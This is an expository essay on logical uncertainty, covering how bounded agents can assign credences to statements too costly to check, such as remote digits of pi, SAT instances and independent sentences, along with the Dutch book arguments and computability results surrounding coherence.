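# Acting on logical statements that are easy to state and hard to check

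## What makes a short statement hard to check

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A programmer can have a program's full code and not know what it will print, and a mathematician can accept every axiom of arithmetic and not know whether some large number is prime. They lack a computation, unlike people unsure of tomorrow's weather, who lack an observation. The usual theories of rational choice don't account for this kind of uncertainty, and the literature tends to illustrate the gap with a remote digit of pi.

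Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which pays the 10^100th binary digit of pi (either 0 or 1), and option B, which pays 0.6 for certain. Under the standard theory, Bayesian decision theory, an agent weights each possible payoff by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply it to this choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, and the only instruction they can derive is to calculate the digit, then take A if it is 1 and B if it is 0.

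The statement "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1" is short only because the notation for numbers is so compact. A hundred or so characters are enough to specify a computation that no physical machine will finish. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need 10^82 seconds for 10^100 steps, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

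Yet B looks like the right choice. If the agent can predict the digit no better than a coin flip, A is worth 0.5 to it, while B is worth 0.6.

### Why the standard theory cannot recommend B

Valuing A at 0.5 relies on a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Yuan's blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) gives these laws for sentences as three rules: a trivial truth gets credence 1, equivalent sentences get the same credence, and for any sentences X and Y, the credence in X equals the credence in "X and Y" plus the credence in "X and not Y".

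The second of those lines is very demanding. Suppose an agent gives credence 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, and the digit is 1. Then "the digit is 1" follows from the axioms. Given the axioms, it is equivalent to a trivial truth, so its credence must be 1. If the digit is 0, the same reasoning makes its credence 0. A credence of 0.5 breaks the rules in either case. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that, by this standard, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of any theorem as of 1+1=2.

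So A is worth exactly 1 or exactly 0 to a coherent agent. This is correct but useless to a bounded agent, one with limited time and memory for computing, because it may be unable to work out which value is right.

A natural repair is to treat calculating the digit as one more option and work out what it is worth. Suppose somebody sells the digit. An agent with credence 0.5 that the digit is 1 expects to take A half the time, for a payoff of 1, and B the other half, for 0.6. The average is 0.8, which is 0.2 more than B alone, so the agent should pay up to 0.2 for the digit. But a coherent agent cannot have a credence of 0.5 here. It already has the right answer and should pay nothing. The theory is therefore wrong about how long to think as well as about what to choose. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper by the five people who wrote *A Formal Approach*, includes a remedy in its requirements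 for a good method: an agent should be able to refine its probabilities on the claims that matter to a decision, and to use only as much effort as the decision needs.

LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page of an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives a short argument that a credence of 0.5 leads to absurdity, but the agent cannot carry it out. One of the two parities of the digit is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the agent will win a billion dollars. If the agent gives the false parity a credence of 0.5, the bet seems to be worth at least 500 million. But to derive the billion from "the digit is odd", the agent needs a proof that the digit is even, which it lacks the resources to find. An otherwise omniscient reasoner would have that proof, so we cannot simply add the 0.5 to such a reasoner.

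Every physical agent is bounded. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary player, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a button. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence, as every physical agent does, so she is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate model of it. The best-known formal model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is in Alexei's position, but no computer could run it because it is uncomputable. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein write, in an abstract reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

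People can still assign probabilities to statements they cannot check. Yuan gives each possible value of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi a probability of about one in ten, although nobody has proved that pi is normal in base ten, a property that would make all ten digits equally frequent in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that learns a similar valuation over a long run of bets, but they deny that any theory could tell people in practice what odds to bet at on a single open conjecture.

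### Statements that cost too much

The pi digit is difficult in the plainest way. A procedure for settling it exists, the procedure always ends, and it takes too long.

Large instances of satisfiability, or SAT, can be difficult in the same way. A propositional formula combines variables, each of them true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". A SAT instance is such a formula together with the question whether some assignment of true and false makes it true. Here is one with three clauses, all of which must hold:

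(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r)

If p is true, the first clause holds, the second requires r to be true, and the third requires q to be false. So the formula is satisfiable, because "p true, q false, r true" satisfies all three clauses. Of the eight possible assignments, the only other one that works is "p false, q true, r false".

Suppose the formula gains two more clauses, (q or not r) and (not q or r). Each rules out one of the surviving assignments, so the longer formula has no satisfying assignment. A short argument proves this without listing all eight cases. The clauses (not q or not r) and (q or not r) together force r to be false, whatever q is. With r false, (not p or r) makes p false and (not q or r) makes q false, which contradicts (p or q). A proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment is called a refutation.

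A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 variables. On many formulas, good solvers skip nearly all of them, so size alone does not make a formula hard. When each clause has at most two parts, as above, a fast method always works. Nobody has found a method that is always fast when clauses have three parts.

Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed polynomial in that length. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates, which are short pieces of evidence that let someone check the answer quickly. Formally, there must be a fast test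 R and a fixed exponent k such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some string y, of length at most |x|^k, passes R(x, y). For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. For the claim that 8051 is not prime, the number 83 is a certificate, since 83 × 97 = 8051.

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which the no-answers have certificates. "This formula has no satisfying assignment" is a coNP claim, because a single satisfying assignment disproves it. Confirming the claim takes a refutation of the formula, which may have to be very long. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. A related conjecture is that NP and coNP differ. As Cook explains, this is equivalent to the claim that no proof system has short proofs for all tautologies (formulas true under every assignment, whose negations are the unsatisfiable ones). Neither conjecture has been proved. If NP and coNP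 differ, a satisfying assignment can still quickly convince an agent who doubts that a formula is satisfiable, but there may be no short proof to convince an agent who doubts that a formula is *un*satisfiable, however helpful its informants are.

A certificate makes a claim easy to check, but the certificate itself can be hard to find. For example, whether a large number has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than some bound is a question with short certificates for both answers. Such a divisor certifies a yes, and the complete list of prime factors certifies a no. Much of internet security still depends on the difficulty of finding these certificates.

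These classes are a rough guide for a bounded agent. Cook remarks that a program needing n^100 steps is polynomial but could never run on an input of length 10. It would need 10^100 steps, the same number that makes the pi digit infeasible to compute. The classes also describe infinite families of questions rather than single questions. For any one formula, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer very quickly, but the agent does not know which one does.

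### Statements that running a search can confirm but perhaps not refute

Running a program for long enough will confirm that it eventually halts, if it does, but no amount of running will show that it never halts. After a trillion steps, the observer has learned only that the program runs for at least a trillion steps.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on the no-instances. The halting problem, the problem of whether a given program eventually stops, is semi-decidable because one can run the program and see if it stops. Turing showed by a diagonal argument that it is not decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that a problem is decidable if its yes-instances and its no-instances are both semi-decidable. One can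 run the two searches side by side until one of them ends. Therefore, no general method can confirm every case of a program running forever.

A little reasoning can often settle a question that a search cannot. For example, a machine that tries every pair of whole numbers, positive or negative, in search of a solution to x² + y² = 3 will never stop. But the only squares up to 3 are 0 and 1, and no two of them add up to 3, so there is no solution. No general method can determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

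Logicians call a sentence Sigma-1 if it has the form "there is an x such that A(x)", where a finite computation settles A(x) for each particular x. "This program halts" is Sigma-1 because it means "there is a step at which the program stops". A Pi-1 sentence has the form "for every x, A(x)", so the negation of a Sigma-1 sentence is Pi-1. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Pi-1. A single counterexample would refute it, but checking even numbers one by one can't prove it.

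Like SAT, the semi-decidable problems have a checking test R(x, y) for their yes-instances, as Cook points out. NP limits the length of y and the time for the test, but semi-decidability limits neither. Adding a limit can make a question decidable but still impractical to check. For example, "This program halts within 10^100 steps" can be checked by running the program, but that could take up to 10^100 steps.

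### Statements that no proof in the theory will settle

The remaining source of difficulty depends on which axioms the agent uses. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas, and a machine can check it line by line. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, the successor of a number, addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it.

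A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has some sentence independent of it, provided the theory's axioms are mechanically recognisable, as those of Peano arithmetic are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that logicians use "undecidable" in two ways, for a single sentence that a theory leaves open and for an infinite class of questions when no single algorithm answers them all. It is safer to use "independent" for sentences and "undecidable" for classes.

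Independence is always relative to a theory, so a statement that one theory cannot settle may be provable in another. Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of numbers built by a certain rule, many of which grow enormously at first, ends at 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. An agent that reasons only in PA will search for a proof forever, but one with stronger axioms can follow Goodstein's. By contrast, the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and according to the encyclopedia there is no indication whether it is true, false or without a truth-value.

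Oddly, the standard theory of credence permits doubt about sentences that Peano arithmetic (PA) can never settle but forbids it about a digit of pi that PA settles by plain calculation. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, about agents that give credence 1 to a theory's axioms. Their credences are coherent exactly when each one equals the chance that the sentence holds in a randomly drawn model of the theory, a model being any structure in which the axioms are true. PA has many models besides the ordinary numbers. A sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove holds in some models and fails in others, so a coherent agent can give it a credence of 0.3 or 0.7. The 10^100th digit of pi is the same in all of them, so a coherent agent must be certain what it is.

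In a LessWrong post, *Logical uncertainty and Mathematical uncertainty* (26 June 2018), Alex Mennen makes a related distinction. He uses "logical uncertainty" for questions that a known procedure would answer but that the agent lacks the resources to run, such as whether a given huge number is the product of exactly two primes. He uses "mathematical uncertainty" for questions with no known procedure, such as the twin prime conjecture (infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) and the Collatz conjecture (halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeating this always leads to 1). Under logical uncertainty, the theory is sure to prove or refute the statement and the agent doesn't know which, while mathematical uncertainty is about what is true, whether or not a proof exists. He treats Sigma-1 sentences as an edge case because PA proves all the true ones but does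 not refute all the false ones. He also suspects that only questions with a known procedure matter in practice.

Most writers use "logical uncertainty" more broadly, to cover both. Mennen's distinction is still useful, but it depends on which procedures people know, and that changes over time, whereas a statement's independence from PA does not. The Collatz conjecture may have an undiscovered proof or refutation in PA, or neither, and an agent that has to bet on it today cannot tell which.

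## Betting arguments about unverified logical beliefs

We can test an agent's credences by looking at which bets they commit it to. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s turned this into an argument for coherence. Suppose an agent with credence p in a statement will pay anything less than p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and will sell such a ticket for anything more than p dollars. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain will then pay 59 cents for each of the two tickets. It spends $1.18 and exactly one ticket pays $1, so it loses 18 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent's credences require it to accept individually but that together are certain to lose it money. According to the argument, credences that allow a Dutch book are irrational.

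### A sure loss on a hidden contradiction

The weather bettor could have found the mistake by adding two numbers. Logical mistakes can be much harder to find, but the argument treats them in the same way. Take the five-clause formula from the previous section, which no assignment satisfies:

(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r) and (q or not r) and (not q or r)

Let p, q and r stand for rain tomorrow in Paris, Quito and Rome, and suppose a formula built from them is contradictory. An agent that hasn't noticed the contradiction might give the formula a credence of 0.5 and pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is true. The agent loses its 49 cents in all eight possible combinations of weather in the three cities. A bookmaker who knows the short refutation can sell the ticket without risk and without a weather forecast. If a contradictory formula had 300 variables,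 the loss would be just as certain, even if nobody could find a refutation.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on a theorem of de Finetti's. Each possible world has a list that assigns 1 to every statement true in that world and 0 to every false one. De Finetti proved that credences escape all Dutch books exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. Contradictions are 0 in every list and logical truths are 1 in every list, so their credences must be 0 and 1 respectively. To avoid Dutch books, an agent must therefore be logically omniscient, in the sense that it recognises every contradiction and every logical truth that it has a credence in.

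A coherent agent can doubt a sentence that is independent of its axioms, but the Dutch book argument still restricts which credences it can combine. An agent that pays 59 cents for a ticket on an independent sentence and 59 cents for a ticket on its negation has spent $1.18 on a pair worth $1, even if no proof ever shows which ticket wins.

Refusing to bet doesn't avoid the problem. In 1998, James Joyce published a parallel argument that replaces money with accuracy. Suppose the error of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0. The five-clause formula is false in every logically possible world, so a credence of 0.5 in it always has an error of 0.25, while a credence of 0 has no error. An agent with a credence of 0.5 is therefore certain to be less accurate than it could have been.

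### Savage's objection

Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, objected that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Under the theory, for example, the person would have to spend $50 on computation to protect a prize of at most $10. The Dutch book argument includes the agent's losses from not knowing the digit but not the cost of finding it out. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

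Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, frame Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn by merely thinking or computing. A coherent agent never learns this way. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who does, by checking Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) implies p), then p", with a four-row truth table. The student starts with some doubt and becomes more confident as each row comes out true, which does not seem irrational.

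### Counting every possibility the agent has left open

Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in the same 1967 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. A loss is certain only relative to some set of worlds, and Hacking used the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, meaning those it has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A world in which the five-clause formula is true is logically impossible, but it is personally possible for an agent that has not found the contradiction. The ticket pays in that world, so by Hacking's standard the bet is not a sure loss for that agent.

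Pettigrew defends this choice of which worlds count by comparing it with stricter ones. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational. If only metaphysically possible worlds counted, it would be irrational not to know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, because they are the same man in every such world. Pettigrew thinks rationality means doing as well as one can from a limited perspective, and that unfinished reasoning limits one's perspective as much as a missing observation does.

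Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the agent has not attended to this. The agent therefore treats all eight combinations of true and false as possible, and any credences from 0 to 1 are a weighted average of them. Suppose its credence is 0.6 in A and 0.3 in C. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket for 59 cents that pays a dollar if A is true, and buy a similar ticket on C from it for 31 cents. The agent is then 28 cents down and can never recover, because whenever it wins a dollar on A, it owes a dollar on C. But the agent still thinks A could be true and C false, in which case it would finish 72 cents ahead. Seeing that C is "A or B" rules out four of the eight combinations, including those in which A is true and C is false. The agent's credence in C must then be at least as high as its credence in A and in B, and no higher than their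 sum. If it also learns that A and B can't both be true, its credence in C must equal the sum.

Hacking's account mainly covers the credences an agent may have at one time. Pettigrew adds a rule for changing them when worlds close. The agent finds weights for its open worlds that reproduce its credences, removes the closed worlds and scales up the rest. Suppose it knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The weights are then 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If it learns that A and B are not both true, it drops the 2/12 and divides the other weights by 10/12, which gives credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent that plans to update differently, using bets placed before and after the discovery.

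Hacking's repair gives almost no guidance about statements the agent has not examined. It allows a credence of 0.99 in a hidden contradiction. It also allows 0.9 as well as 0.5 for the pi digit, so an agent choosing between a bet on the digit and a guaranteed 0.6 may take either. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to relaxed versions of coherence in general, which leave open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

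### Pettigrew and his critics

Sinan Dogramaci worries that a rule like Hacking's is empty, since somebody might reasonably doubt any given statement. Pettigrew replies that the rule can still require each person to be certain of some statements, though there is no statement it requires everyone to be certain of. He has derived many times for his students that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so the rule requires him to be certain of it. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5, he would break the rule.

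An outsider could also, in principle, use bets to find out which implications an agent has seen. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) compares a ticket that pays if C is true with one that pays the same amount if at least one of A and C is true. An agent that sees that A implies C will value the tickets equally, because C is true whenever A is. An agent that prefers the second ticket has missed the implication. The paper also proves that an observer who sees only bets on single sentences can never rule out that the agent is a perfect logician who handles probabilities badly. So a price of 0.5 on a hidden contradiction does not by itself show that the agent missed the contradiction.

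A harder objection is that the problem of omniscience returns, because a statement might be true in every open world without the agent noticing. Pettigrew answers that nobody can rule out every world in which a statement is false without realising they have done so. The weather example suggests otherwise. Suppose a reliable friend tells the agent the first four clauses of the formula on four different days, and each time the agent rules out the weather that conflicts with the new clause. Together, the four clauses rule out every combination except rain in Quito alone. Hacking's rule then requires the agent to be certain of rain in Quito, but an agent that has never put the clauses together could easily not know that it is raining there. Pettigrew could reply that the agent rules out a combination only when it notices that it has. But then the rule comes close to requiring agents to be certain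 of whatever they already realise must be true.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's account fails to capture what ordinary people can and cannot infer with limited resources. It also seems to excuse laziness, because an agent that never reasons never closes a world. Pettigrew answers both objections by proposing a duty to reason whenever the expected benefit to later decisions outweighs the effort. He derives this duty from a theorem of I. J. Good's. It implies that a logic teacher has no excuse for doubting a law that a beginner may reasonably doubt, and that an agent who can reason without effort ought to be logically omniscient. Pettigrew admits he has no model of how reasoning closes worlds, and suggests that he might adopt Skipper and Bjerring's.

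### Implications as facts to learn

Daniel Garber developed Hacking's idea in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein wrote his equations for gravity. The anomaly seems to support the equations, but a scientist who already gives the anomaly credence 1 can't become surer of it. In Garber's account, the scientist instead learns that the equations *imply* the anomaly. Garber treats that claim as an unanalysed sentence with its own credence, restricted only by a few basic facts about implication, such as that a true theory cannot imply something false.

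Suppose the scientist's credences are:

- 0.3 that the equations are true and imply the anomaly
- 0.1 that they are true and don't imply it
- 0.2 that they are false and imply it
- 0.4 that they are false and don't imply it

The scientist's initial credence in the equations is 0.4. This includes a credence of 0.3 that the equations are true and the implication holds. The scientist also has a credence of 0.2 that the equations are false and the implication holds. Learning that the implication holds leaves only these two possibilities, so the credence in the equations rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. An agent can treat "The axioms of arithmetic imply that the digit is 1" in the same way, half-believing it at first and learning it later.

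But Garber doesn't explain where the starting numbers come from. If the 0.3 and the 0.1 are swapped, the same discovery lowers the credence in the equations from 0.4 to about 0.33. His agent must still be certain of every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not". The five-clause formula is the negation of such a tautology, so the repair doesn't help with satisfiability.

### Smaller languages and degrees of incoherence

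In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only over a set of sentences small enough for the agent's resources. The agent's credences must respect only the logical connections it can establish within that set. If the set contains "the digit is 1", "the digit is 0" and the fact that exactly one of these is true, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent but 0.6 and 0.6 are not, because they add up to more than 1. The calculation that would settle the digit is outside the set, so the agent can be uncertain about the digit without being incoherent.

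This repair gives up stability, because credences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in C are acceptable while the stock lacks the connection between the two sentences but become incoherent as soon as the agent adds it. Gaifman's approach also has to limit what the stock contains, whereas Pettigrew considers it an advantage of his own view that it doesn't have to confine an agent's reasoning to a restricted language.

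Seidenfeld and his co-authors keep the usual standard of coherence and measure how far an agent falls short of it. They propose using rates of incoherence, a measure from 1999, as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. The rate is the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. If we ignore the odd cents and divide by the total stake, the weather bettor loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets, a rate of 0.1. The agent with credence 0.5 in the hidden contradiction has a rate of 0.5.

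This measure distinguishes large logical mistakes from small ones, but an agent cannot calculate its own rate of loss without knowing the facts it is unsure about. The measure can also rank credences oddly. Suppose an agent gives each of the ten possible values of a remote decimal digit of pi a credence of 0.1. A bookmaker who knows the digit can buy the winning ticket for about 10 cents and collect a dollar, so the rate is 0.9. If the agent instead gives all ten values a credence of 0.5, which is absurd, the rate is only 0.5. These figures depend on how the loss is scaled, so anyone who uses the measure must first defend a scale.

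### Bookmakers who must also compute

Ellery Eells noted that to exploit an agent, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. One could reply that bookmakers have to compute too. If nobody can work out the 10^100th digit of pi, nobody can exploit an agent for being unsure of it. So perhaps betting arguments should consider only bookmakers with bounded resources.

Limiting the bookmaker to the agent's computing power does not protect the agent from losing, because the bookmaker can start from the answer. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and then offer bets on whether 8051 is prime. With much larger primes, the bookmaker still does one multiplication, but the agent may face a computation it can never finish. If the agent gives "this number is prime" a credence of 0.5, it will accept bets that the bookmaker knows it will lose.

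But people also lose money to insiders who know the result of a race, and we don't call them irrational. They just lack information, and the sensible response is to be suspicious of the offer. If losing to someone who knows a number's factors is the same kind of misfortune, it isn't evidence of irrationality either, which is what Hacking thought.

The restriction to bounded bookmakers also permits too much when there is only one bet, because nobody can exploit a credence of either 0.5 or 0.9 in the remote digit. In a long series of bets, however, a bookmaker can exploit an agent who is too confident. Suppose an agent pays 89 cents for a ticket on "the nth binary digit of pi is 1" for one n after another, each time before it can compute the digit. If about half the digits are 1, a bookmaker who sells it every ticket gains about 39 cents per ticket on average, or about $39 over a hundred bets,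 without being able to predict any digit. The bookmaker must still wait for someone to compute the digits.

### Which requirements the bets support

Garrabrant and colleagues collected twelve requirements for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, many of them from earlier writers:

1. A program can compute the credences and refine them over time.
2. The credences become coherent in the limit.
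3. They are approximately coherent along the way.
4. Where the agent knows nothing better, they match the rate at which similar claims are true.
5. They are calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements with credence 0.7 are true.
6. They are not extreme without a basis in proof.
7. Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a credence above 0.
8. Given enough time, they predict sequences about as well as any computable predictor.
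9. Conditional credences approximately obey Bayes' theorem.
10. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
11. The agent expects its later credences to be more accurate than its present ones.
12. Nobody can run a Dutch book against the agent in practice.

They report that the first and last of these imply the other ten, if "in practice" refers to a market where no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The older betting arguments support a weaker conclusion.

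Betting arguments give no reason to require a computable method for pricing bets on logical statements. An agent that got perfect prices from an uncomputable source would never lose a bet. The method has to be computable because somebody has to be able to run it.

Coherence in the limit has strong support. If the price of a ticket swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader can buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time, without knowing whether the statement is true. If prices settle at values that don't add up, a trader can exploit them as in the weather example. But the requirement concerns only the limit, so it places no bound on an agent's credence on the day the agent must choose.

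Betting arguments support credences that match observed frequencies when there is a long series of similar statements that someone eventually settles, as with the computable digits of pi. They give less guidance on an isolated conjecture. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, but a Dutch book argument doesn't determine how much they should raise it.

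## What theorems say about independent statements

A coherent agent can doubt independent sentences, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But no program can be coherent, no matter how long it runs before answering. It would have to calculate every remote digit of pi, find every proof, and pick a sensible credence for each remaining sentence.

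### No program computes coherent credences

A credence function is computable if some program takes a sentence and a margin of error, always stops, and prints a number within that margin of the sentence's credence. If a computable credence function is coherent and gives credence 1 to the axioms of PA, it also gives credence 1 to every theorem of PA.

This does not by itself contradict the fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. The function could also give credence 1 to sentences that are not theorems, and a program that only approximates credences can't always distinguish 1 from a number slightly below it.

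Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, get around both problems by using the credences to build a theory, one sentence at a time. Here is a version of the argument with explicit numbers. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list. The program keeps a conjunction C of the sentences it has accepted so far, and a positive number a such that C has a credence of at least a. At the start, C is a trivial truth and a is 1. The program then repeats three steps:

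1. Take the next sentence s on the list. The credence in C is the sum of the credences in "C and s" and "C and not s", so at least one of these is a/2 or more.
2. Compute both credences to within a/8 and accept whichever of s and "not s" gets the larger estimate. That estimate is at least 3a/8, so the true credence is at least a/4.
3. Add the accepted sentence to C, replace a by a/4, and go on.

The guaranteed credence shrinks from 1 to 1/4 to 1/16 and so on, but it never reaches 0.

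The accepted sentences form a complete theory, because the program accepts either s or "not s" for every s. They are also consistent. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many accepted sentences, and the conjunction of those sentences would then have credence 0, but every conjunction the program builds has positive credence. The theory includes PA because the negation of each axiom has credence 0, so the program never accepts that negation. The theory is computable because we can find out whether it contains a given sentence by running the program until it reaches that sentence.

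The Gödel–Rosser theorem shows that no such theory exists. Gödel's own proof assumed a little more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) introduced an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that proves Gödel's and Rosser's theorems directly in terms of computer programs. A short argument in that style starts by supposing that a program can decide what the theory contains. We can then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and checks whether the theory contains the sentence "p, run on its own code, prints 0". D prints 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

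If D prints 1 when run on its own code, the theory contains the sentence "D, run on its own code, prints 0", which is false. If D prints 0, the theory contains the negation of that sentence, which is false in that case. Either way, PA can prove what D prints, because the run can be checked step by step. The theory includes PA, so it contains a contradiction.

Independent sentences cause all of this trouble. If there were none, a program could find the credence for any sentence s by searching for a proof of s and a proof of "not s" at the same time. That search never ends when s is independent, because neither proof exists.

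### Gaifman's condition on quantifiers

Coherence puts few limits on credences in sentences with "for every" or "there is". If PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, a coherent agent can be certain that 4 is a sum of two primes, that 6 is, and so on through every even number, and still have a credence of only 0.5 in the conjecture. In 1964, Gaifman introduced a condition that rules this out. With P for credence, it is:

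P(there is an x such that A(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) or A(1) or ... or A(n))

Equivalently, the credence in "for every x, A(x)" must be the limit, as n grows, of the credences in "A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)". An agent certain of each of these conjunctions must therefore be certain of the general law.

The condition is natural if everything in the domain has a name. "All swans are white" then means "the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on". Mercier and colleagues show that people who picture the world this way have already accepted the condition, because coherence over possible worlds implies it if every world contains the same named objects and nothing else.

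An agent that accepts PA and meets the condition has credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and credence 0 in every falsehood. If a Sigma-1 sentence is true, PA proves it from an example, so the agent's credence in it is 1. If it is false, PA refutes each instance, so the agent has credence 0 in every finite disjunction of its instances and, by the condition, in the whole sentence. Pi-1 sentences are negations of Sigma-1 sentences, so the agent's credences in those are correct too. For a sentence "there is an x such that B(x)" where each B(x) is Pi-1, the agent already has the correct credence in every B(x), so the condition forces the correct credence in the whole sentence. The same step works for any number of further quantifiers.

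Tarski's theorem states that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to write a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. No formula of arithmetic defines the agent's credences either, because the true sentences are the ones with credence 1, so a formula that defined the credences would also define truth.

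Credences that meet Gaifman's condition are much worse than uncomputable. No program can list the programs that never halt, but a short formula defines them. Even a machine that could answer every question about halting could not compute these credences.

Gaifman and Marc Snir knew about this difficulty in 1982. They required definable credences only for simple empirical sentences, which have no quantifiers, because these credences fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this makes the arithmetic pointless. They take their standard from Hilary Putnam, who wanted probabilities that covered a language rich enough to express science and were accessible enough to serve as the design of a learning machine.

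### What a program can reach in the limit

Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's condition and return to ordinary coherence, which depends on what PA proves. Some credences of this kind are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print, for each sentence, an endless series of estimates that converges to the sentence's credence.

One way is to go through the list of sentences again, accepting each s unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, and accepting "not s" if they do. A program can't do this directly, because it can't confirm that no refutation exists. It can search for t steps, treat s as unrefuted if it finds no refutation, and revise its answer later with a larger t. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely many times.

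A single complete theory gives every sentence a credence of 0 or 1, which no evidence could change. So Mercier and colleagues build several complete theories from different starting assumptions and take a weighted average of their credences. For example, if a theory built from PA plus "PA is consistent" has weight 0.7 and one built from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has weight 0.3, the credence in PA's consistency is 0.7. An agent that comes to believe PA is consistent can update in the usual way, which Yuan describes as throwing out the models in which PA is inconsistent.

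The agent never knows how good its current estimate is. It can't even compute estimates that approach every credence from below. The credence in s is 1 minus the credence in "not s", so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and the two together would make the credences computable, which they are not. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. Nobody knows that rate for these credences, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that "a miss here is as good as a mile" for finite beings.

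*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) adds a requirement on the agent's estimates, because coherence in the limit does not restrict any single estimate. Suppose a fast program generates an endless series of triples of sentences, and PA proves of each triple that exactly one member is true. The agent's nth estimates for the three members of the nth triple must have a sum that tends to 1 as n grows, even if the proofs grow so quickly that the agent can't have found them by its nth estimate. It follows that when a fast program generates a series of theorems, the nth estimate for the nth theorem tends to 1. The estimates for an independent sentence and its negation must also add up to 1 in the limit, but the requirement does not determine either estimate.

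### The price of learning general laws

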